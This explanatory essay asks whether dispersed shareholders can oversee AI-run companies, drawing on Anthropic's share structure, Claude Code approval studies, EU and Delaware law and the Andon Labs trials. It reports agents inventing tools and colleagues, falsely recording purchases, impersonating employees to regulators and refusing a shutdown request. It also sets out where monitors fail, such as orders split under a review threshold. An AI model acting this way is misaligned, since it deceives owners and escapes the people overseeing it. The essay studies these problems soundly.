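The large fund managers usually vote their blocks for the people already in charge. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reported that in 2025 Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the candidates who challenged sitting boards at companies in the broad Russell 3000 index, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), a review of the 50 largest American fund managers, found that the top ten supported management more than the other 40 did. Many challengers may have deserved to lose. Still, anyone who wanted to remove a board for failing to supervise its AI manager would have to persuade a handful of fund managers, and would be unlikely to succeed.

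Fund managers have begun to divide their blocks of votes. *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship* describes how each of the three is splitting its voting team into two, with separate policies and decision makers. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, argue that the old voting blocs have fractured, which makes results harder to predict. Vanguard also lets investors in some funds choose the policy by which it votes their portion of the shares. According to Semafor, only 82,000 of the 10 million investors eligible in 2024 did so. Vanguard (2026) reported that by September 2026 more than half a million investors were taking part and the programme covered about $4 trillion of assets. Participation has grown rapidly, but it is still only about one in twenty of even the number eligible in 2024. These investors also choose a general policy rather than voting on each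 question, so a saver who dislikes one warehouse's use of robots has no obvious way to express that. AI could do the reading and voting for her, though many savers might then rely on the same model.

A small shareholder can also try to get all the others to vote on a proposal. Randall (2026) reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that average support for such proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, its highest level in recent years, while the number of proposals reached a new low. Under a federal regulation called Rule 14a-8, American companies must include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting materials they send out at their own expense. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, proposed to abolish the rule and leave the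 matter to state law and each company's own documents. If the rule were abolished and a company refused to circulate a proposal, the shareholder might have to pay for a campaign herself, as Rockefeller did.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

All these calculations assume that shares carry votes in proportion to ownership, but they don't have to. The largest share offering on record is an example. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of the company, which was previously private.

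Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock. Votes and claims on profit are largely separate:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
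| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. The co-founders' single share carries a majority of that general vote, so when they agree, ordinary shareholders can't decide the election of any director. A small holder's chance of casting the deciding vote, which was one in 5,600 at the warehouse, is then zero. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites Anthropic's own warning that votes from Class A shares generally won't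 change the result of a ballot or the choice of directors.

If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, however, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, so the ordinary shares would decide. Even then, the public would not be the only voters who mattered. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or almost 1.7 billion for the seven, more than the company sold in the offering. The special share lapses once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

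The trust does not answer to owners in the usual sense. It has five trustee positions, one of them vacant at the time of the offering, and the trustees choose their own colleagues and successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was still not public in October. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the co-founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, and will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

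Anthropic presents the arrangement as a safeguard. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. If shareholders mostly wanted faster profits, spreading votes more widely could make the company less careful. This argument has some merit, and dividing board elections between the trust and the co-founders does let one small group check another. But the arrangement relies on choosing the right few people and on their choosing good successors, which is a different idea from the one Freeman, Meade and Rawls defended.

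Investors have largely accepted such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Buyers may have good financial reasons to accept these terms, since technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The third premise, that ownership stays dispersed, therefore isn't enough to keep control spread out, because millions of people could own most of the economy's robots and AI companies while a few dozen held the deciding votes.

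Owners can also have influence without votes. According to Zinner, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, and neither can vote on general matters. But Google is one of several suppliers with a stake in the company, and suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. A pension saver has no such contract. If the warehouse's AI manager ran on one of Anthropic's models, she could own shares in both companies and have a tiny share of the vote for the warehouse's board, but no say over who builds and updates the model that makes the warehouse's 50,000 decisions a day.

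## How well people supervise AI managers

Shareholders who agree on what they want still depend on other people to make sure it happens. They elect a board, the board sets rules for the AI manager, and the warehouse's two supervisors check what the AI manager does. The first premise of the argument for dispersed ownership is that owners can supervise and overrule their machines. Whether they can depends on how much the two supervisors can check and how well they check it.

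### Four hundred decisions out of 50,000

Suppose each supervisor can carefully review 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, spending 2.4 minutes on each. Two supervisors can then review 400 of the AI manager's 50,000 daily decisions, or 0.8%. The company would need 250 supervisors to review them all, and it would have to compete with warehouses that employed two.

Supervisors who review 400 decisions a day, or 0.8% of the total, can see more than 0.8% of the faulty ones if they choose well. If they choose at random, each faulty decision has a 99.2% chance of going unreviewed, so the chance of seeing at least one of k faulty decisions in a day is 1 − 0.992ᵏ.

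| Faulty decisions per day | Chance of seeing at least one that day | Average wait to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 1 day |
| 50 | 33% | 3 days |
| 5 | 4% | 25 days |
| 1 | 0.8% | 125 days |

Supervisors who check a random sample find common faults quickly. If the AI manager misreads an address format and misroutes 500 parcels a day, they will almost certainly see one of them on the first day. A rare fault could continue for weeks, and a single disastrous order would very probably go through without them seeing it. The table also assumes that supervisors recognise every fault they look at.

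A spending threshold protects better against the disastrous order. If 150 decisions a day commit more than $5,000 each, the supervisors can approve all of them beforehand and still have 250 reviews left. But a threshold can miss harm that comes in small amounts. A pricing error that overcharges 20,000 customers a day by $2 each costs them $40,000 a day, though no single charge comes near the threshold. An AI manager that splits a $9,000 order evenly between two suppliers also stays under it, whether or not the purpose was to avoid review. Limits on totals, such as weekly spending on one type of part, would catch some of these cases.

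Under review by exception, software flags unusual decisions and people see only those. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 decisions are seriously wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the sound ones. The supervisors then receive 45 real problems mixed with about 500 false alarms, which is more than they can review carefully. Because about eleven in twelve alarms are false, supervisors may learn to dismiss them. The other five serious errors never reach the supervisors. A less sensitive filter would shorten the queue but miss more errors. The company would do best to combine the methods and keep perhaps 100 reviews for a random sample, because people who see only what a filter flags can't tell what it misses.

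### Why supervisors stop noticing

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial plants and aircraft, describes the main difficulty. Designers automate a process partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators to deal with whatever couldn't be automated. The operators have to watch a process that hardly ever goes wrong, and even motivated people can't keep that up for much more than half an hour. When something does go wrong, they have to take over a task they no longer practise, probably in unusual conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

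A dispatcher who planned van routes for ten years before the AI manager arrived can probably spot an absurd route at a glance. After five years of approving the AI's routes, she may be slower to notice one, and a successor who has only approved routes may never have learned to spot one.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, makes this worse. Green (2021), who studies governments' use of algorithms, discusses two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a supervisor whose screen shows no problem ignores a growing pile of unsorted parcels. In a commission error, a person follows the system's bad advice, for example by approving an order for 10,000 boxes when the shelves are already full. People also override sound advice for bad reasons, so a supervisor who intervenes more often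 isn't necessarily a better one.

Supervisors can rely too much on a system they don't trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A person over-relies if she accepts a wrong output or delegates a task she should have kept. By this definition, a supervisor over-relies on an AI manager she distrusts if she approves its mistakes because she has a long queue to get through.

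Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the person in charge resorts to shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who supervise this way question claims and look for evidence less often, so they gradually get worse at both.

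Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may produce agents that write more such summaries. Supervisors would then question even less. An agent that could predict which kinds of mistakes people rarely check for might also learn to make its mistakes of those kinds.

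Decades of research on automation support the claim about attention, but there is less evidence so far that using AI agents erodes people's skills. Some of that evidence is programmers' own accounts, and one cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a very different task from running a warehouse. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Losing a skill can be harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it matters little if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. But judging a manager's decisions is a much broader skill, and AI managers are less reliable than calculators.

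One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but a tired person may not read them, and a wrong explanation can make her more confident in a wrong decision.

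Some of the remedies they list would be easy to try at the warehouse. A supervisor could write down her own decision before seeing the AI manager's, review related decisions as a batch, or plan routes by hand one day a month. The company could also plant known errors among the decisions it sends for review. Five a day would take up about 1% of the supervisors' capacity and give 100 tests in 20 working days, enough to tell a supervisor who catches most errors from one who catches few. But planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and a supervisor whose bonus depends on catching them may learn to spot planted errors but few real ones. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

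### What programmers catch

Some of the best recent figures on human approval of AI actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared human approval with an automated check. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

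The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A warehouse supervisor who spends 2.4 minutes on each decision would reach her fiftieth after two hours.

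These testers had no project of their own at risk, so people guarding their own company's data might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run longer without interruption. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch less than half as many as the automated check. If the warehouse's supervisors recognised only 13.6% of the faulty decisions in their random sample, their chance of noticing a fault that affected 500 decisions a day on its first day would fall from 98% to 42%.

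People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They aren't necessarily careless in approving so many requests, since most commands are harmless. But a programmer can more easily disagree with a plan than with a routine command. Similarly, a supervisor might do more good by examining next month's pricing policy than by approving 200 prices.

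Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

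### Decay, or better-placed intervention?

Experienced users of Claude Code more often let the agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

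Anthropic interprets experienced users' behavior as a more useful form of oversight, in which they watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

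The less favourable reading is that people are simply supervising less. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the same data as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They leave at least 90% of turns uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's business customers and outside developers, people also seem less involved when the work is harder. People were involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic warns that its method tends to overestimate involvement.

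Other explanations fit the figures too. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder projects, and newcomers may approve more because the default settings required them to. The study covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start.

Neither rate shows whether people stepped in when it mattered. The experiment with planted commands measured that, but only for people who approved requests one at a time, not for people who watched and interrupted. Programmers also have an advantage over the warehouse's supervisors because they can test code before releasing it. The supervisors may not find out for months that a pricing rule is driving customers away. Anthropic cautions that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form,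 where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### When the checker is also an AI

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. So by default, many users now monitor the AI's actions and can step in, instead of approving actions beforehand.

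Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check works in stages. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a second AI model judges riskier ones. This model sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders anything the first pass blocks. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

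In Anthropic's early tests, the full check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to tidy up some work, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared record of it. Anthropic concluded that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

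A checker with the same error rates could still make the supervisors' job manageable. If 50 of the warehouse's 50,000 daily decisions were seriously wrong, the checker would flag about 240 decisions, of which about 41 would be real problems. Two people could review all 240 carefully and have time for 160 more reviews, covering large orders and a random sample. The checker would miss eight or nine serious errors a day, and the random sample would be the supervisors' main chance of finding them.

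Control over the AI manager then depends heavily on who controls the checker. Anthropic wrote the fixed part of its checker's instructions and the default rules, and customers can add to the lists of what to trust, block or allow. A board that accepts the defaults without reading them leaves those choices to its supplier. Understanding the rules, testing them and changing them when they fail would give the board more control than clicking "approve" 50,000 times.

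A checker may also share the AI manager's blind spots, especially if both run on models from the same developer. Suppose one checker misses 11% of dangerous actions. Adding a second with the same miss rate would reduce the share that gets past both to about 1% if they failed independently, but it wouldn't help if both missed the same actions. Outside testing can reveal some of these gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's checker with artificial examples and recommended changes. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

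### People managed by software

The people an AI manager directs can notice mistakes its supervisors miss. A courier who loses an hour's pay will probably notice the same day, even if no supervisor checks her case. Giving her a right to an explanation and a human review therefore helps the company oversee the AI. It doesn't help with harm that nobody recognises, such as work the software never offered her, or with mistakes workers are afraid to report.

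About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Management by algorithm began in food delivery and ride-hailing but has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to overrule decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. They must answer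 a worker's request for a review within two weeks.

One of the four working conditions for control is that the reviewer can bear the consequences of intervening. Protection from dismissal is important because a reviewer who would lose her job for overruling the software doesn't meet that condition. Reviewer capacity is a smaller obstacle here than at the warehouse. If platforms suspended 1% of the 43 million workers each year, and a person spent an hour on every case, the whole EU would need about 270 full-time reviewers.

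Most of these workers can't rely on the directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A month before the deadline, Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Bronowicka and Kocher support the upper house's proposal to require food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly, because many couriers in Germany work for subcontractors.

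### Do oversight duties work?

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of company. Its Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that supplies it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

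Article 14 doesn't apply yet because EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules from their original date of 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this date applies to systems used in employment. An AI manager that hires or dismisses people would therefore have to meet the requirements from then, while one that only set parcel prices would probably never have to.

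Even then, the Act will require much less of the company that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for its customers, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige customers to carry out the measures the provider specifies. A customer must assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. The warehouse could perhaps comply by sending its two supervisors on a course and giving them a stop button. The button would halt the robots, but it couldn't recall a payment or dismissal notice that the AI manager had already sent.

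Green's critique of human oversight goes further, because it applies even to companies and governments that obey the rules. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be able to overrule an algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is formally in charge. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm. Green, who teaches at the Ford School, was still making a similar point about working conditions in 2025, saying that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

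Courts can sometimes recognize when human review is only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled under European data protection law that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts of several drivers accused of fraud. But the drivers had to sue and appeal to establish this, which few workers can afford to do.

Most of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that advise officials, and it predates AI agents. The Claude Code experiment suggests he was right about requiring people to approve one action after another. Anthropic uses its own findings to argue against laws that would require human approval of every action. The argument suits its business but is sound, since such a law would have protected users against only about one in seven of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The evidence against human review of dismissals is weaker.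 Those decisions are much rarer, and the worker can point out what the software got wrong.

Green proposes instead that an institution justify its use of an algorithm in advance. The institution would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the case. The warehouse company could similarly test its supervisors with planted errors before the AI manager took over, and every year afterwards. Its annual report could give the share of planted errors that the supervisors caught, so that its 100,000 shareholders, who will never read 50,000 decisions a day, could vote against a board that let that share fall too low.

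## Trials of AI-run companies and the legal position of their owners

Planted errors can show how well supervisors check an AI manager, but not how the manager handles real customers, suppliers and employees over months. Much of the public evidence on that comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them small businesses to run. Its trials with Anthropic began in 2025 with an agent selling from a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By spring 2026, Andon Labs had also put agents in charge of a shop and a café, both with human staff.

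### Project Vend

For about a month in early 2025, an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

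The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic never found out what had triggered the claim.

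Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures such as requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

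Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper by setting targets and approving financial decisions. This agent refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they shared so many weaknesses. This supports the worry that an AI checker can have the same blind spots as the AI manager it checks, though the evidence comes from one small business.

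People outside the chain of command caught some of the worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a customer as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted, then announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. The project's organisers had to take back control. Their one firm safeguard throughout was that the agent could not pay for purchases itself and had to ask a person.

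By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at just over $14,000 and says that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly. During one promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla pickup truck for $1. The agent later estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue. After being asked whether the promotion was viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

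The business was small enough for Andon Labs' staff to read almost every conversation with customers. But they couldn't read all the agents' reasoning, internal messages and use of tools, so they used other AI models to search these for problems. The models that monitored the agents in real time received only short stretches of text and often couldn't determine whether an agent's statement was true. One agent described in detail a purchasing tool that it didn't have, and another invented a pricing team of four named people. An owner who asks her AI manager how it sets prices may get a fluent but false answer. She would then wrongly believe that she met the second working condition for control, which is understanding why the system acts as it does.

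Later trials went better, at least when nobody was trying to break the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending agent into giving away its entire stock. But in June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted that humans could run the office vending machine much better than the agent did. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, the kind of trick that had fooled earlier agents. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. It handled single tasks well but handled dozens of simultaneous requests badly.

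One of the journalists asked the agent to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal may have been correct, since the journalist didn't own the business and an AI manager that any customer could switch off would be useless. But the owner should be able to stop the system without its agreement. Andon Labs wrote in its 2025 report that it had never seen an agent refuse to be shut down.

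### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired two full-time employees. It watches the shop through security cameras and talks to staff and customers by phone and email.

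The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*. Rent alone would use up the original budget in a little over 13 months. Early figures in Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* show about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales. The agent predicted a profit within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A reporter who visited in September found no customers in the shop, which was still losing money.

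The agent mistakenly ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. Some of its other mistakes affected people directly. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It interviewed job applicants by phone for five to 15 minutes and didn't always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked. When two doctors visited in June, the agent was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment, so the doctors bought two mugs by email instead. This took about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

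The shop became better known for dismissing an employee. Details in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* suggest that Andon Labs' staff prompted the decision, although news reports presented it as the first time an AI had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier, and had given warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy. Staff told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the agent first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after more prompting. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

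The people in this case kept raising the question until the answer changed, and then approved the answer. This differs from the usual worry about human oversight, which is that a person will approve whatever the machine proposes. Petersson commented that a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI managers are ruthless, and better evidence that a record of who signed a decision can be a poor guide to who made it.

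*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog written in the agent's voice, describes the agent as more independent. According to the post, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when its tools break or it is uncertain about strategy. This is plausible for orders, prices and schedules. But Andon Labs' earlier agents made up tools and colleagues, so the agent's own description of its independence is weak evidence without the logs.

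### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with another agent, Mona, as its manager. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

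The café took about 44,000 kronor ($4,700) in its first two weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators during the same period. By the time sales had passed $5,700, less than $5,000 of the starting budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Much of the spending on a new café happens before it opens, so this doesn't prove the café was failing. But many of the 50 to 80 people who came each day were curious about the AI, and an ordinary café couldn't rely on that interest.

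The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, but a barista told the AFP news agency that the agent messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies out of his own pocket. His interview appears in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, in which an Andon Labs staff member also says that the company would have intervened if the agent had set a low salary. The inspectors evidently didn't treat the problems the barista noticed as a reason to fail the café, which supports the case for giving workers a way to complain to a human.

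### An unusually attentive owner

In all these trials the human owners did more than collect the profits. They signed the leases, formally employed the staff, guaranteed their pay and decided when to intervene. In the vending business they also handled refunds, approved purchases and reviewed at least some outgoing emails. On the four working conditions, Andon Labs knew most of what its agents were doing, understood them better than a typical customer would, could stop them, and could afford to lose the money.

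Few owners would be in that position. Andon Labs' founders told the Observer that they were running the shop because they thought such businesses were coming anyway and wanted to measure how much autonomy an AI could responsibly have. For them, an order for 120 eggs is a useful result. An ordinary café owner would have to pay for the eggs and would not have time to read the agent's logs. She would learn little even from a profitable trial unless the accounts included the hours people spent supervising the agent and fixing its mistakes.

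The trials had no comparison group of human managers running the same shop with the same budget and customers either, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was the agent's fault. Many new shops lose money. The office customers made the job harder by trying to trick the agents, though publicity helped by bringing people in. Newer models might also avoid many of the errors. Petersson guessed in June 2026 that an AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years, but success with a vending machine is little help in judging that.

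The trials provide little evidence about dispersed ownership, because one small company made all the owner's decisions and could make them within hours. Skyfall, an AI company, plans to buy an existing company and put an AI chief executive in charge, which would be closer to ordinary business. An established company has past accounts, so its owner could compare results before and after the change. It also has employees and customers who did not agree to take part in an experiment, and its owner would have to decide how much of Andon Labs' safety net to provide.

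### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Andon Labs acted as employer, tenant and payer for its agents. An owner who wanted to be less involved legally would need a legal form that allowed it. The US state of Delaware, where about 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering one. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which a committee can exempt participants from particular state rules.

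The manager of an AIC must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes decisions and acts towards set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company must have exactly one owner, called the member, and the member can transfer its interest only as a whole. The member may be a person or a Delaware corporation, partnership, trust or limited liability company, but only organisations can apply to join the sandbox.

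Both the AI manager and the member must document every action in a signed record. At 50,000 decisions a day, the warehouse could produce more than 18 million records a year. The records would help an auditor reconstruct what happened, and the member could inspect any of them. But a signed record can still be false. The agent that shopped for Fortune's conference recorded purchases it hadn't made, and it could have signed those entries too.

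The company must also have enough capital for the type of business it does, and be able to stay in business and pay its debts when they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or assets close to cash. The draft lets Delaware's Secretary of State set the minimum. If the Secretary set it at $250,000, for example, an AIC with debts of $1 million would need more than $1.25 million in assets, including at least $250,000 in cash or assets close to cash.

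Applicants for the sandbox must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent and describe how they would stop unauthorised activity quickly. The sandbox's administrator can suspend a test at once and order the company dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These valuable safeguards are stricter in this respect than the law for an ordinary company that uses the same software.

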